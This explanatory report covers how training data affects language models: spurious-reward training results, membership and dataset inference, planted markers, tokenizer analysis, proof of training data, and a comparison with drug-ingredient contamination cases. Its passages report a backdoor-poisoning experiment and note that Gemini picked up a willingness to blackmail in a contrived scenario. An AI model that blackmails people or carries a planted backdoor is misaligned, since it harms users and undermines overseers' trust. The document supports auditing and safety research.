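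The same stage of training raised OLMo 3's probability of choosing pesto from 27% to 67%. Parikh suspects that the AI models that decided which answers were better passed on their own preferences. One of the three models, Tulu 3, learned from answers that GPT-4o had rated, and preference training moved its choices 8 points toward GPT-4o's preferred brands. The search covered only explicit recommendations, so the data may contain a subtler pattern. The timing is also uncertain for the smaller OLMo 3 model, because when it wrote answers freely, its brand choices changed only during reinforcement learning. Even so, it is hard to see how someone reading the data, let alone a summary of it, would have predicted the shift toward pesto.

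### Why random rewards helped Qwen but not OLMo

When developers use reinforcement learning to teach mathematics, software normally checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave rewards at random instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard test, compared with 29.1 points with genuine rewards. Rewarding certain wrong answers improved its score by 24.1 points. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with genuine rewards.

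Shao and colleagues traced the difference to Qwen's habit of often reasoning by writing computer code, even though it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of problems right when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%. In a revised version of the paper, they attribute this increase to a rule in the training software that limits the size of each update. They argue that the rule favors whatever the model already tends to do, so training can strengthen a habit without any information about which answers are correct.

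The habit of using code can't fully explain the gain. Qwen's score rose from 49.4% to about 71%, but using code for every problem at its original accuracy would have raised it to only 60.9%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that the test was in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, both rates were zero. The researchers then generated fresh arithmetic problems, on which only genuine rewards steadily improved performance. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. They also found that part of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that gains from reinforcement learning should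 at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account with evidence from Qwen's internal processing. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation: stronger models make fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts and settings.

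The best evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards comes from OLMo 2. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested its checkpoints on synthetic arithmetic problems. Random rewards did little for checkpoints from pretraining, but some runs improved greatly when they started from checkpoints from midtraining, which added more task-focused text. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the researchers also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%.

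The model can't have been recalling answers to questions made of random tokens. More likely, it already had the skill, and training made it use the skill more reliably. But the best runs overstate the typical gain. In a related experiment, the average gain was never more than 13.7 points.

Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but not every case in which random rewards work. The debate has lasted partly because Qwen's training data isn't public. If it were, anyone could count the test problems in it, though they would still have to work out how much those problems contributed to the gain.

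### Explanations found afterward and predictions made in advance

Nearly all of these findings are explanations that researchers reached after seeing how a model behaved. A corpus has so many properties that someone who already knows the result can usually find one that fits. For example, nobody used Qwen's habit of reasoning in code to predict that training with random rewards would improve the model, though the habit looks like an obvious clue now.

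In an advance prediction, researchers use the data to forecast a result before anyone trains the model, and the forecast can turn out to be wrong. By that standard, research on these model families has one clear success, Bhalla and colleagues' forecast of how preference data would change a model's answers. Their work also partly explained a behavior already observed, since Ai2 describes the model's greater compliance with harmful requests as a known problem that the team traced back to examples.

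Other forecasts, such as DataDecide's rankings of corpora, are useful for predicting general ability but require trained models as well as data. For Olmicro, Ai2 fitted a trend to the test scores of the four smaller models and predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. Nobody seems to have forecast the behavior of an open-data assistant from its full corpus before its developer trained it.

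Researchers often expect a particular result when they run an experiment but rarely publish that expectation first, so the true number of successful predictions may be higher. Failed predictions are even less likely to be published.

A proper test would now need fairly little compute, since the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight GPUs. A research group could apply Chan's method to a new corpus before training a model on it, giving some forecasters the full data and others only a summary.

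### Whether the results apply to closed frontier models

Post-training is a strong reason for doubt. It accounted for less than 1% of OLMo 3's training text, by the token counts in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, and leading developers do far more of it. It can also change a model a great deal without any new data. For OLMo 3.1, Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, making more passes over the same dataset. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose by more than 20 points, an improvement that even a complete copy of the data would not have revealed.

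Synthetic data limits how much even fully published training data can explain about a model's behavior. In half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen 3 32B, whose own training data is not public. Parikh could test GPT-4o's preferences only on a newer version than the one that had rated Tulu 3's answers. GPT-6 Astra was trained on the output of at least three earlier OpenAI models, so publishing its whole corpus would probably leave more of its behavior unexplained than publishing OLMo's did.

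Size also affects whether these results apply to other models, since the largest OLMo and Marin models have only 32 billion parameters. The random-reward case shows that a result from one family may not hold in another even when the models are about the same size.

Still, some results also hold for closed models. Parikh's 102 models came from every major lab, and the switch from famous brands to recommended ones appeared across them, although only the open models show the stage at which it happens. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares Google's closed Gemini with OLMo. It studies several unwanted traits that Gemini acquired from fine-tuning on example answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived scenario. Filtering out examples of bad behavior often worked poorly. For some small sets of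 prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the prompts didn't. This fits the evidence from open models that which model wrote the synthetic data can matter more than what the data is about. Engels and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, still don't know which examples pass on the behavior.

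## Checking a developer's claims about training data against the model

Anyone who doubts what Ai2 says about OLMo 3's training data can search the data. With a closed model, an outsider has only the developer's description and the model itself. Training on a text changes a model slightly, and researchers have developed tests for such changes. These tests can expose some false claims about training data but are much worse at confirming true ones.

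### What a test can confirm or refute

A developer can claim that it did or did not train on particular data. OpenAI, for example, named Common Crawl in its EU summary and answered "no" to training on people's interactions with the model. A test that finds clear traces of a text in a model confirms a claim that the developer used the text and refutes a claim that it didn't. If the test finds no traces, it settles neither claim, because most texts leave traces too faint to detect.

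The most informative claims for forecasting dangerous abilities are that something is absent from the training data, such as a developer's statement that it removed papers on viruses. A test of this kind could disprove such a claim but not confirm it.

### Testing a single text

Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version has four steps:

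1. Run the text through the model and calculate the average loss per token. A low loss means that the model predicts the text well, possibly because it trained on it.
2. Do the same for similar texts that the model can't have seen.
3. Choose a threshold that few of the unseen texts fall below, such as one in 100.
4. Flag the text if its loss is below the threshold.

The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. Researchers often use the AUC to summarize performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the test rates a random training text as more likely to come from the training data than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

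A model also predicts clichés and legal boilerplate well without having seen the particular document. More elaborate scores therefore try to correct for how predictable a text is, for instance by subtracting the loss of a reference model, a second model that didn't train on the text.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five membership inference scores on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, comparing passages from the Pile's training portion with passages its makers had held back. No score reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. One reason is that developers usually show a model each document about once, among billions of others. Another is that unseen text is rarely entirely new. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia passages also appeared somewhere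 in the training data.

The tests can also miss text that the model has effectively seen. When Duan's team replaced a single token in a training passage with a random one, the plain loss test stopped flagging the passage, although almost all of its information was still there. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) similarly notes that paraphrases can preserve sensitive information without matching the original string. A developer that trained on a rewritten version of a dangerous paper could therefore pass a test for the original.

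### Why accuracy misleads

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what one document does to a model. The researchers repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B but replaced a small part of the data with their own documents, one chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. Ai2 had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so the researchers could compare the two models directly.

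One document from each of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents was inserted into the training data once. The inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs, so training on a document does have an effect. But with a single threshold for all documents and a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones, even with a nearly ideal reference model that no outsider would have.

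Suppose an auditor applies this test to 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data.

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 998 |
| Not flagged | 192 | 98,802 |

More than 99% of the documents the test flags are false alarms. The test gives the right answer for 98.8% of all documents, but a test that never flagged anything would be right for 99.8%.

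The likelihood ratio of a flag is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 3.8, so a flag is modest evidence that the developer used the document. When the test doesn't flag a document, the ratio is 0.962 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.97, so the lack of a flag is almost no evidence that the developer left the document out.

Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the test detected 52% of short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The detection rate for papers rose with repetition, to 41% for those inserted four times and 79% for those inserted eight times, though these two figures come from only about 100 pairs each. The official post-training left 89% of the average effect in place, so a developer can't rely on post-training to remove the evidence.

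### Tests that were detecting dates

Several earlier studies reported much better results, but many of their tests were partly measuring when a text was written. These studies commonly used texts from before a model's cutoff as the training examples and texts from after it as the unseen ones. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr examined eight published benchmarks and beat the best reported result on each without looking at any model.

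On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, the best published test identified 43.2% of the training examples at a 5% false positive rate. A rule based only on the dates mentioned in each passage identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on word choice identified 94.7%. Even texts written a month apart can differ detectably. Scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a file name associated with a computer-vision conference.

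*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the problem by replacing WikiMIA's supposed training examples with older Wikipedia text that Pythia had never seen. A leading test still separated this older text from the newer articles, with an AUC of 0.7, so it would have wrongly indicated that the developer had trained on the held-out text.

These failures left open whether a much more powerful test would work. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one that few outsiders could afford. They trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of a dataset to measure how including a text in the training data changed a model's loss on it. With 128 such models for comparison, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 for normally trained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters.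 It reached about 0.8 for a model trained on the same data ten times.

Many individual verdicts were nearly arbitrary and could change with the random seed. Both this study and Banaei's used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Duan's team found larger Pythia models slightly easier to test, but Hayes's team found no consistent trend when the amount of data grew with the model.

### Testing a whole dataset

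Weak evidence from many texts can add up. Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a collection, such as a novelist's chapters, without trying to decide about any one text. Maini's team proposed this procedure:

1. The author supplies published texts and comparable texts that no developer could have seen, such as rejected drafts.
2. The tester divides each group in half.
3. Using the first halves, the tester calculates 52 membership scores for each text and fits a formula that best separates the published texts from the unpublished ones.
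4. The tester applies the formula to the second halves and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain.

The researchers tried this on Pythia models and all 20 subsets of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the test detected every subset at a p-value threshold of 0.1 and raised no false alarms when they compared two sets of unseen texts. That threshold is lenient, since chance alone would falsely flag one in ten developers who hadn't trained on the texts, but many of the p-values were far lower.

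Banaei's experiment shows how quickly the evidence accumulates. For a test that detects training 80% of the time and has a 5% false alarm rate, the number of matched pairs needed is roughly:

n = ((1.64 + 0.84) ÷ d)²

Here d is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The two numbers in the formula come from the chosen false alarm and detection rates. With the nearly ideal reference model, d was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough. With only the checkpoint that Ai2 released before midtraining, d fell to about 0.27 and the test needed 87 pairs.

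The test's reliability depends on how comparable the unseen texts are to the texts being checked. Adding thousands of scientific papers to the training data also made the model better at predicting papers it had never seen, and this side effect was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers, and a larger collection would not have corrected this error.

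Few authors have a thousand comparable unpublished texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a model to generate substitutes, but any difference between human and generated writing could look like evidence of training. The standard method also needs the model's loss, which companies often don't reveal. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) avoids the need for loss by fine-tuning the model on part of the suspect dataset and measuring how much its answers on the rest change. The change is larger for data the model has already trained on. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also needs only the model's output, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the dataset.

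A newer method tests whether a model was trained on a suspect dataset by looking inside the model for associations learned from that data. In *idSCD* (2026), Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues tested classifiers built from a 14-million-parameter model. They measured how strongly each classifier associated certain words with certain labels, such as particular emotions, and compared these associations with those of a classifier trained only on the suspect dataset. On emotion datasets, the AUC was 0.98. But the method requires the model's parameters and starting checkpoint, and nobody has shown that it works on a large general-purpose model.

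It can also mistake one dataset for another that resembles it. That error would be serious in a copyright case but matters less for predicting behavior, because two datasets that teach a model the same associations will often have similar effects.

### What would count as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that these tests can't support an accusation against the developer of a commercial model, however good the scores become. A convincing accusation needs a known false positive rate, which is how often the test would give a positive result for a developer that hadn't used the text. Measuring that rate directly would mean training the same model repeatedly without the text. Outsiders don't have the rest of the data or the training method, and the cost would be prohibitive even if they did.

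Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem, as Zhang's team illustrates with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its corpus. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about the books. Comparing the novels with a version about Leo Osborne would therefore wrongly suggest that the model was trained on them.

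This objection is very strong in court but weaker for a forecaster. A forecaster predicting whether a model can discuss Harry Potter doesn't need to know whether it learned about him from the novels or from Wikipedia. The objection still matters when the forecaster wants to know whether a developer's account is honest.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: long verbatim passages, random markers and watermarks.

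**Verbatim passages.** If a model writes out a long, distinctive passage after a short prompt, it almost certainly trained on that passage. As a rough guide, the false positive rate is at most the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. For example, if each token in a 50-token passage had two plausible options, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible passages, and a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the right one by luck. This assumes that all continuations are equally likely. A famous slogan or a list of numbers is poor evidence because its continuation is easy to predict.

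ChatGPT reproduced part of a *New York Times* article in this way, and one of the benchmarks that Das's team examined is built on books that GPT-3 had memorized. A summary of a book is much weaker evidence. Some writers who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but it could have learned the plots from Wikipedia. A verbatim passage does show that the passage was in the data, but the developer may have had only a quotation from a website rather than the whole book.

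Failure to extract a text from a model is hardly evidence that the text was missing from the training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test most strongly flagged as training data, 713 of which really were. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract would have required more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

**Random markers.** A publisher can also plant evidence in advance. It picks a random string from a large set, hides it in the code of a web page and keeps the rest of the set unpublished. After a developer releases a model, the publisher ranks all the strings by the model's loss. If the developer didn't collect the page, the planted string is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so:

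false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

A publisher can hide one of N meaningless strings in its text and accuse the developer of training on that text only if the hidden string is among the k strings with the lowest loss. The false accusation rate is then at most k/N, or 1% with 1,000 strings and a cutoff at the top 10. Nobody quotes such a string, so this test avoids the Harry Potter problem, in which a model may have learned a passage from quotations elsewhere.

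**Watermarks.** A watermark spreads a similar signal through the wording by slightly favoring words from a secret random list. A model trained on watermarked text can pick up this preference. Zhang's team cites detection when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. That share is realistic for a fine-tuning dataset, but very few publishers could supply 5% of a pretraining corpus.

Markers could make some safety claims easier to check. The keepers of a restricted pathogen database could plant markers in its files, and if tests showed that a model had been trained on one, that would refute its developer's claim to have excluded the database. But nobody can add markers to copies that developers have already collected, and a developer that cleans its data carefully may remove the markers while still training on just as much of the real content.

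### Estimating languages from the tokenizer

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, provides a different kind of evidence. Most developers build it with a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes, which for English are mostly letters, and merges the pair that most often appears side by side in a sample of text into one token. It then repeats the merging step thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore records which combinations were most common in the sample.

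In an invented example, "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 letters of English and 5 times in Dutch, while "en" occurs 10 times in English and 35 times in Dutch. If the tokenizer merged "en" before "th", then "en" was at least as common in the whole sample. With s as the Dutch share:

35s + 10(1 − s) ≥ 5s + 30(1 − s)

This gives s ≥ 0.4, so the sample was at least 40% Dutch. Each further merge adds a constraint, and together these constraints can narrow the estimate considerably.

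*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) precisely recovered the proportions of different kinds of data in tests on tokenizers whose training mix was known. Its estimates for released tokenizers were 39% non-English data for GPT-4o and 47% for Mistral NeMo, and about 60% code for both GPT-3.5 and Claude.

These figures describe the sample used to build the tokenizer, which may differ greatly from the model's training data. The same analysis found that Meta had extended GPT-3.5's tokenizer for Llama 3 mainly to handle other languages, which made up 48% of the sample. Yet Meta said only 8% of Llama 3.1's training mix was multilingual. A tokenizer is better evidence of which languages a developer wanted to handle efficiently than of how much text in each language the model was trained on. A developer can also reuse an old tokenizer for a new model.

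### Proof of training data

To convince outsiders of its claims about training data, a developer could let someone check the training process itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any procedure of this kind a proof of training data. The developer commits to a record of the data, its order, the training code and a series of checkpoints, in a form that it can't alter later. A verifier reruns selected stretches of training, starting each from one checkpoint and checking whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The developer also has to commit to the random seed in advance, so that it can't search for one that makes a false record look right.

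The verifier can also use the fact that a model briefly overfits to the text it was just trained on. If the developer lists a text for a certain stretch of training, the next checkpoint should predict that text unusually well. In Banaei's results, the inserted documents had no measurable effect until the model was trained on them. The effect was then sharp, and 39% of it remained after another 4,000 to 6,000 updates. Checkpoints saved during training therefore contain much stronger evidence than the finished model does.

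Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks on an earlier scheme called proof of learning. The computing power needed depends on how much of the training the verifier repeats. Repeating 1% takes about 1% of the original computing power, which is still a lot for a leading model. The developer also has to store the checkpoints and give the verifier access to its data and code.

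Spot checks are more likely to catch large deceptions than small ones. Suppose a verifier picks 10 of 1,000 stretches at random. If the developer falsified 100 of the 1,000, the verifier has about a 65% chance of picking at least one falsified stretch. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 1%.

A verifier can miss small changes even when it picks the right stretch of training to check. Repeating a calculation on different hardware gives slightly different results, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. The effect of a few extra documents could be smaller than that tolerance, and even the 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment might go unnoticed. Omitting a few documents from the recorded data would be similarly hard to detect, because the effect of a single text varies so much. A proof of this kind could confirm that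 a corpus was about 17% code, but it would be much less reliable for ruling out a planted backdoor.

### Which disclosures outsiders can test

Without the developer's cooperation, outsiders can test only some of what developers now disclose, and usually in one direction.

| Disclosure | Possible test | What a positive result would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date of data collection | Questions about later events, without web search | The stated date is too early |
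| Languages | Order of merges, if the tokenizer is public | Approximate shares in the tokenizer's sample |
| Named public dataset | Dataset inference with comparable unseen text | The model trained on the dataset or something very similar |
| List of scraped sites | Markers planted by site owners, or long verbatim passages | The data included text from a site missing from the list |
| "No" to using customers' conversations | Markers that users put in their own conversations | The answer is probably false |
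| Removal of a subject | Markers or verbatim passages from specialist texts | Some of the material remained |
| Amount of data, or each source's share | No reliable test | – |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | No reliable test | – |

These tests can check almost nothing in a vague answer. A marker from a news site can't contradict OpenAI's answer of "region-specific portals", because OpenAI named no sites. Answers would also be easier to check if the Commission insisted on the domain names its form asks for.

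The Commission could run better tests than the public can. Maini's team designed dataset inference for a trusted third party with access to the model's loss, and the Commission's power to evaluate models might provide that access. The Commission could also ask developers to keep a random sample of each major dataset out of training, which would provide the comparable unseen text that outsiders usually lack. This would help confirm a developer's claim that it used a dataset. To verify that a developer left data out, the Commission would still have to search the corpus and confirm that the model trained on that corpus and nothing else.

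## Raw materials and supplier checks in drug manufacturing as a comparison

Drug manufacturers also depend on other people's descriptions of what they use. A company may buy an ingredient from a factory on another continent, through several traders, with a document stating its identity and purity. Regulators require the company to verify some of that information itself. Outsiders could base their requests to AI developers on these rules, though two kinds of poisoning show how such rules can fail.

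### How a drug company checks an ingredient

The US rule is 21 CFR 211.84, *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It covers every ingredient of a drug. An international guideline, ICH Q7, covers the manufacture of active ingredients, the substances that give drugs their effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes it as *Q7 Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2016). Together they describe roughly this process:

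1. The company writes a specification, which lists the properties the ingredient must have, such as purity and strength, and the limits for each.
2. It evaluates the supplier. Q7 recommends fully analyzing at least three batches before relying on the supplier for some of the tests.
3. The supplier provides a certificate of analysis for each batch, with the tests, the limits and the results.
4. The company keeps the delivery out of production, takes samples and runs at least one identity test, to confirm that the ingredient is the substance named on the label.
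5. It tests the other properties itself or accepts the certificate. A company that accepts certificates must confirm the supplier's results from time to time.
6. Its quality unit releases the batch or rejects it.

Under the US rule, a certificate can replace most tests but never the identity test. Under Q7, a trader that issues a new certificate should name the original manufacturer and provide a copy of the manufacturer's certificate, so that the buyer can trace the material. Companies also audit suppliers. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements*, they must keep their reports on whether a supplier is qualified and show them to inspectors.

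### Heparin that passed its tests

Heparin prevents blood clots, and millions of Americans receive it each year, for instance before surgery or dialysis. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the supply chain. Small workshops in Chinese villages processed pig intestines. Consolidators mixed the output of many workshops and sold this crude heparin to manufacturers, who refined it.

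In January 2008, US health officials learned that dialysis patients were having severe allergic reactions. Within days they suspected heparin from Baxter, one of two companies that each supplied about half the US market. Baxter recalled nine lots on January 17. It soon wanted to recall almost all its heparin, but the FDA had it wait until February 29, when the agency was sure the other company could prevent a shortage.

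The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), which is made by adding sulfate groups to chondroitin sulfate, a cheap natural product. OSCS is chemically similar to heparin, and FDA investigators believe that Chinese producers of crude heparin added it to cut costs.

Contaminated batches of heparin passed the standard test because it measured how well a sample slowed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) explains that this approach relied on the assumption that any contaminant would make heparin weaker. But the contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), slows clotting too. It also triggers the release of bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* describes this fall in blood pressure as the likely cause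 of many of the deaths.

A company that followed Q7 carefully could still have missed the problem. The guideline recommends profiling the impurities in a typical batch, which might have revealed an unfamiliar impurity, but it normally exempts ingredients from animal tissue, such as heparin.

FDA brought in outside scientists in February, published screening methods on March 6 and identified OSCS on March 17. The new tests examined the molecules instead of their effect on blood. Nuclear magnetic resonance shows a substance's structure as a pattern of peaks. Analysts recognize heparin by 16 of them, and a changed pattern suggests that something else is present. Capillary electrophoresis uses an electric field to separate molecules in a narrow tube, where OSCS moves differently because it carries more charge. Nuclear magnetic resonance could detect OSCS at 0.5% of a sample, and capillary electrophoresis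 at 1%. US standards later replaced electrophoresis with a form of chromatography that can detect 0.1% or less. Devlin and colleagues warn that these tests mainly target OSCS and might miss a different contaminant.

Estimates of the deaths vary. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81, along with 785 reports of serious reactions, while Devlin and colleagues give more than 100 in North America alone. According to GAO, FDA analyzed 94 reports of deaths and judged heparin the probable cause of three, but it couldn't tell whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the 94 reports included a lot number.

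The evidence that contaminated heparin made people ill is stronger. Researchers compared 21 dialysis centers that reported reactions with 23 that didn't, and found a significant link between the reactions and Baxter's heparin. The FDA received reports of 176 harmful events for February 2008, compared with 13 for February 2007 and 7 for February 2009.

Yet knowing that heparin contained the contaminant wasn't enough to predict whether it would harm patients. At one Brazilian hospital, patients received heparin containing about 5% OSCS, and none had an allergic reaction or a sudden fall in blood pressure. Laboratory tests showed that this OSCS didn't start the usual reaction in blood, perhaps because it had lost some of its sulfate during shipping or storage.

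In 2008, manufacturers tested samples they had kept from older batches and found OSCS in crude heparin from as early as May 2006, well over a year before the outbreak. Nobody established who had added it. FDA hadn't inspected any Chinese heparin firm in the 20 months before the crisis. Chinese officials denied that the contamination had happened in China and refused to let FDA conduct a criminal investigation there. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* later concluded that someone had deliberately added such contaminants in the first steps of production. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012) blames poor oversight and supply-chain management.

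In a later report, GAO cites the heparin case and melamine in pet food as examples of "economic adulteration". Melamine is rich in nitrogen, which laboratories measure to estimate protein, so it too improved a test result without improving the product. A company that sells training data would be similarly tempted to raise its score without improving the data if developers paid according to an automatic quality score.

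### Syrups that nobody tested

Diethylene glycol is an industrial solvent that can cause kidney failure and death. It resembles glycerin and propylene glycol, two liquids that manufacturers use in syrups, and it is cheaper than either.

In 2006, diethylene glycol killed at least 100 people in Panama after a government laboratory mixed it into cough syrup, believing it was glycerin. *The New York Times* traced the liquid to a Chinese factory the following year. Three trading companies had handled it without testing it. Its certificate falsely attested to its purity, and traders had removed the manufacturer's name from the document.

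Pakistan's drug regulator found suspect drums of propylene glycol while investigating contaminated medicines. Springer Medicine, summarizing a 2024 alert from the World Health Organization (WHO), reports that the drums contained 0.76% to 100% ethylene glycol, a related poison. IDDO's *Medical Product Alerts* lists another WHO alert that year about falsified propylene glycol sold as pharmaceutical grade.

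A basic identity test would detect the drum of pure ethylene glycol but might miss the one with 0.76% contamination, because nearly all of that liquid could match the label. US drug standards therefore include a limit of 0.1% for each poison in the identity tests for glycerin and propylene glycol, so a manufacturer has to check for them itself and can't accept a certificate instead.

The poisonings have continued. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* (2025) identified three Indian syrups that contained diethylene glycol. *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India* (Eglovitch, 2025) cited at least 20 child deaths, and South First's *WHO sounds alarm on toxic Indian cough syrups* cited at least 23. In October 2025, India's drug regulator said inspectors had found manufacturers using ingredients without the required testing of every batch.

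Manufacturers had plenty of warning from four earlier WHO alerts about contaminated liquid medicines, all issued in 2022 and 2023 and listed in the Malta Medicines Authority's *Substandard (contaminated) Syrup Medicines*. India limited cough syrup sales to licensed pharmacies in June 2026, according to Ensegundos.do's *Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños* (2026). Goyal and Raju blame legal loopholes and regulatory failures for a pattern of such cases in *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (2026).

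The tests in the heparin specification didn't measure the property that mattered. With the syrups, chemists had known about the poison for decades and had a test for it, but companies trusted a document or skipped the test. Checks on training data can fail in both ways. A developer could screen number sequences for offensive content and miss a preference that the sequences pass on through subliminal learning. It could also accept a vendor's statement that humans wrote every example without checking it.

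### Applying the controls to training data

In AI, Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where manufacturers supply one with each component, and Shen and colleagues compared disclosures with nutrition labels. Drug rules go further because they require drug manufacturers to test the raw materials they receive.

| Control in drug manufacturing | Counterpart for training data | How well it carries over |
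|---|---|---|
| Specification | Limits on what a corpus may contain | Poorly, because few limits have a known effect on behavior |
| Certificate of analysis | Datasheet or EU summary | Partly, because most give sources but few measurements |
| Identity test | Confirming that the files are the dataset named | Well |
| Periodic confirmation of the supplier's results | Repeating a vendor's counts and filters on a sample | Well for common material, poorly for rare material |
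| Supplier audit | Inspecting data vendors, crawlers and the models that write synthetic data | Fairly well, though nobody can audit the whole web |
| Retained samples | An archived copy of the training data | Well |

An identity test for data can be cheaper and more exact than one for a chemical. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from a file, and changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the hash. If the publisher of a dataset posts its hash, a developer can confirm that it received the right version, and an auditor can later confirm that the developer still has the same files. The test would show which edition of Common Crawl a developer had downloaded, which most EU summaries don't disclose. It wouldn't show that the developer trained on those files, or that they were harmless.

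### Where the comparison breaks down

The limit on diethylene glycol works because doctors know the substance is poisonous. Few properties of training data have such a well-established link to a model's behavior. The best example is probably the strong filter O'Brien's team used, which amounts to a specification and had a measured effect on the model's knowledge of biological threats. Nobody could write a similar rule to prevent flattery or deception. For those traits, developers are in much the same position as heparin manufacturers in 2007, who had a test but didn't know it measured the wrong thing.

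Sampling is also less reliable for a corpus than for a well-mixed powder. A small sample of the powder contains about the same share of a contaminant as the whole batch, but a corpus is a collection of separate documents, and a sample can easily miss the harmful ones. Suppose the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment were hidden in a corpus the size of Apertus's, and every document was 1,000 tokens long. An inspector who read a million documents chosen at random would have about a 1.5% chance of seeing any of the 250.

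Averages can hide problems in both drug ingredients and training data. When a drug company has to sample the top, middle and bottom of a container, the US rule forbids combining the samples for testing, presumably because mixing could hide a bad layer. Auditors should likewise score the parts of a training dataset separately, since Kowal and colleagues found that training on part of a dataset could make a model far more malicious than training on the whole.

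However, testing each part of the training data isn't enough, because its effect depends on the whole mixture. Under Q7, manufacturers should not blend a failed batch with good ones to bring the result within limits. This advice makes sense only if a batch is good or bad regardless of what else goes into the product. Text from 4chan would fail almost any specification, yet adding some of it to the training data made Li and colleagues' models easier to detoxify.

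Drug companies also learn a medicine's effects from trials in patients rather than predicting them from its specification. They then use the specification to keep later batches like the ones they tested. AI developers have less need for this consistency check because every copy of a finished model is the same. A new version is the closest equivalent to a new batch, but developers usually change the data and training method on purpose, so they have to test it again.

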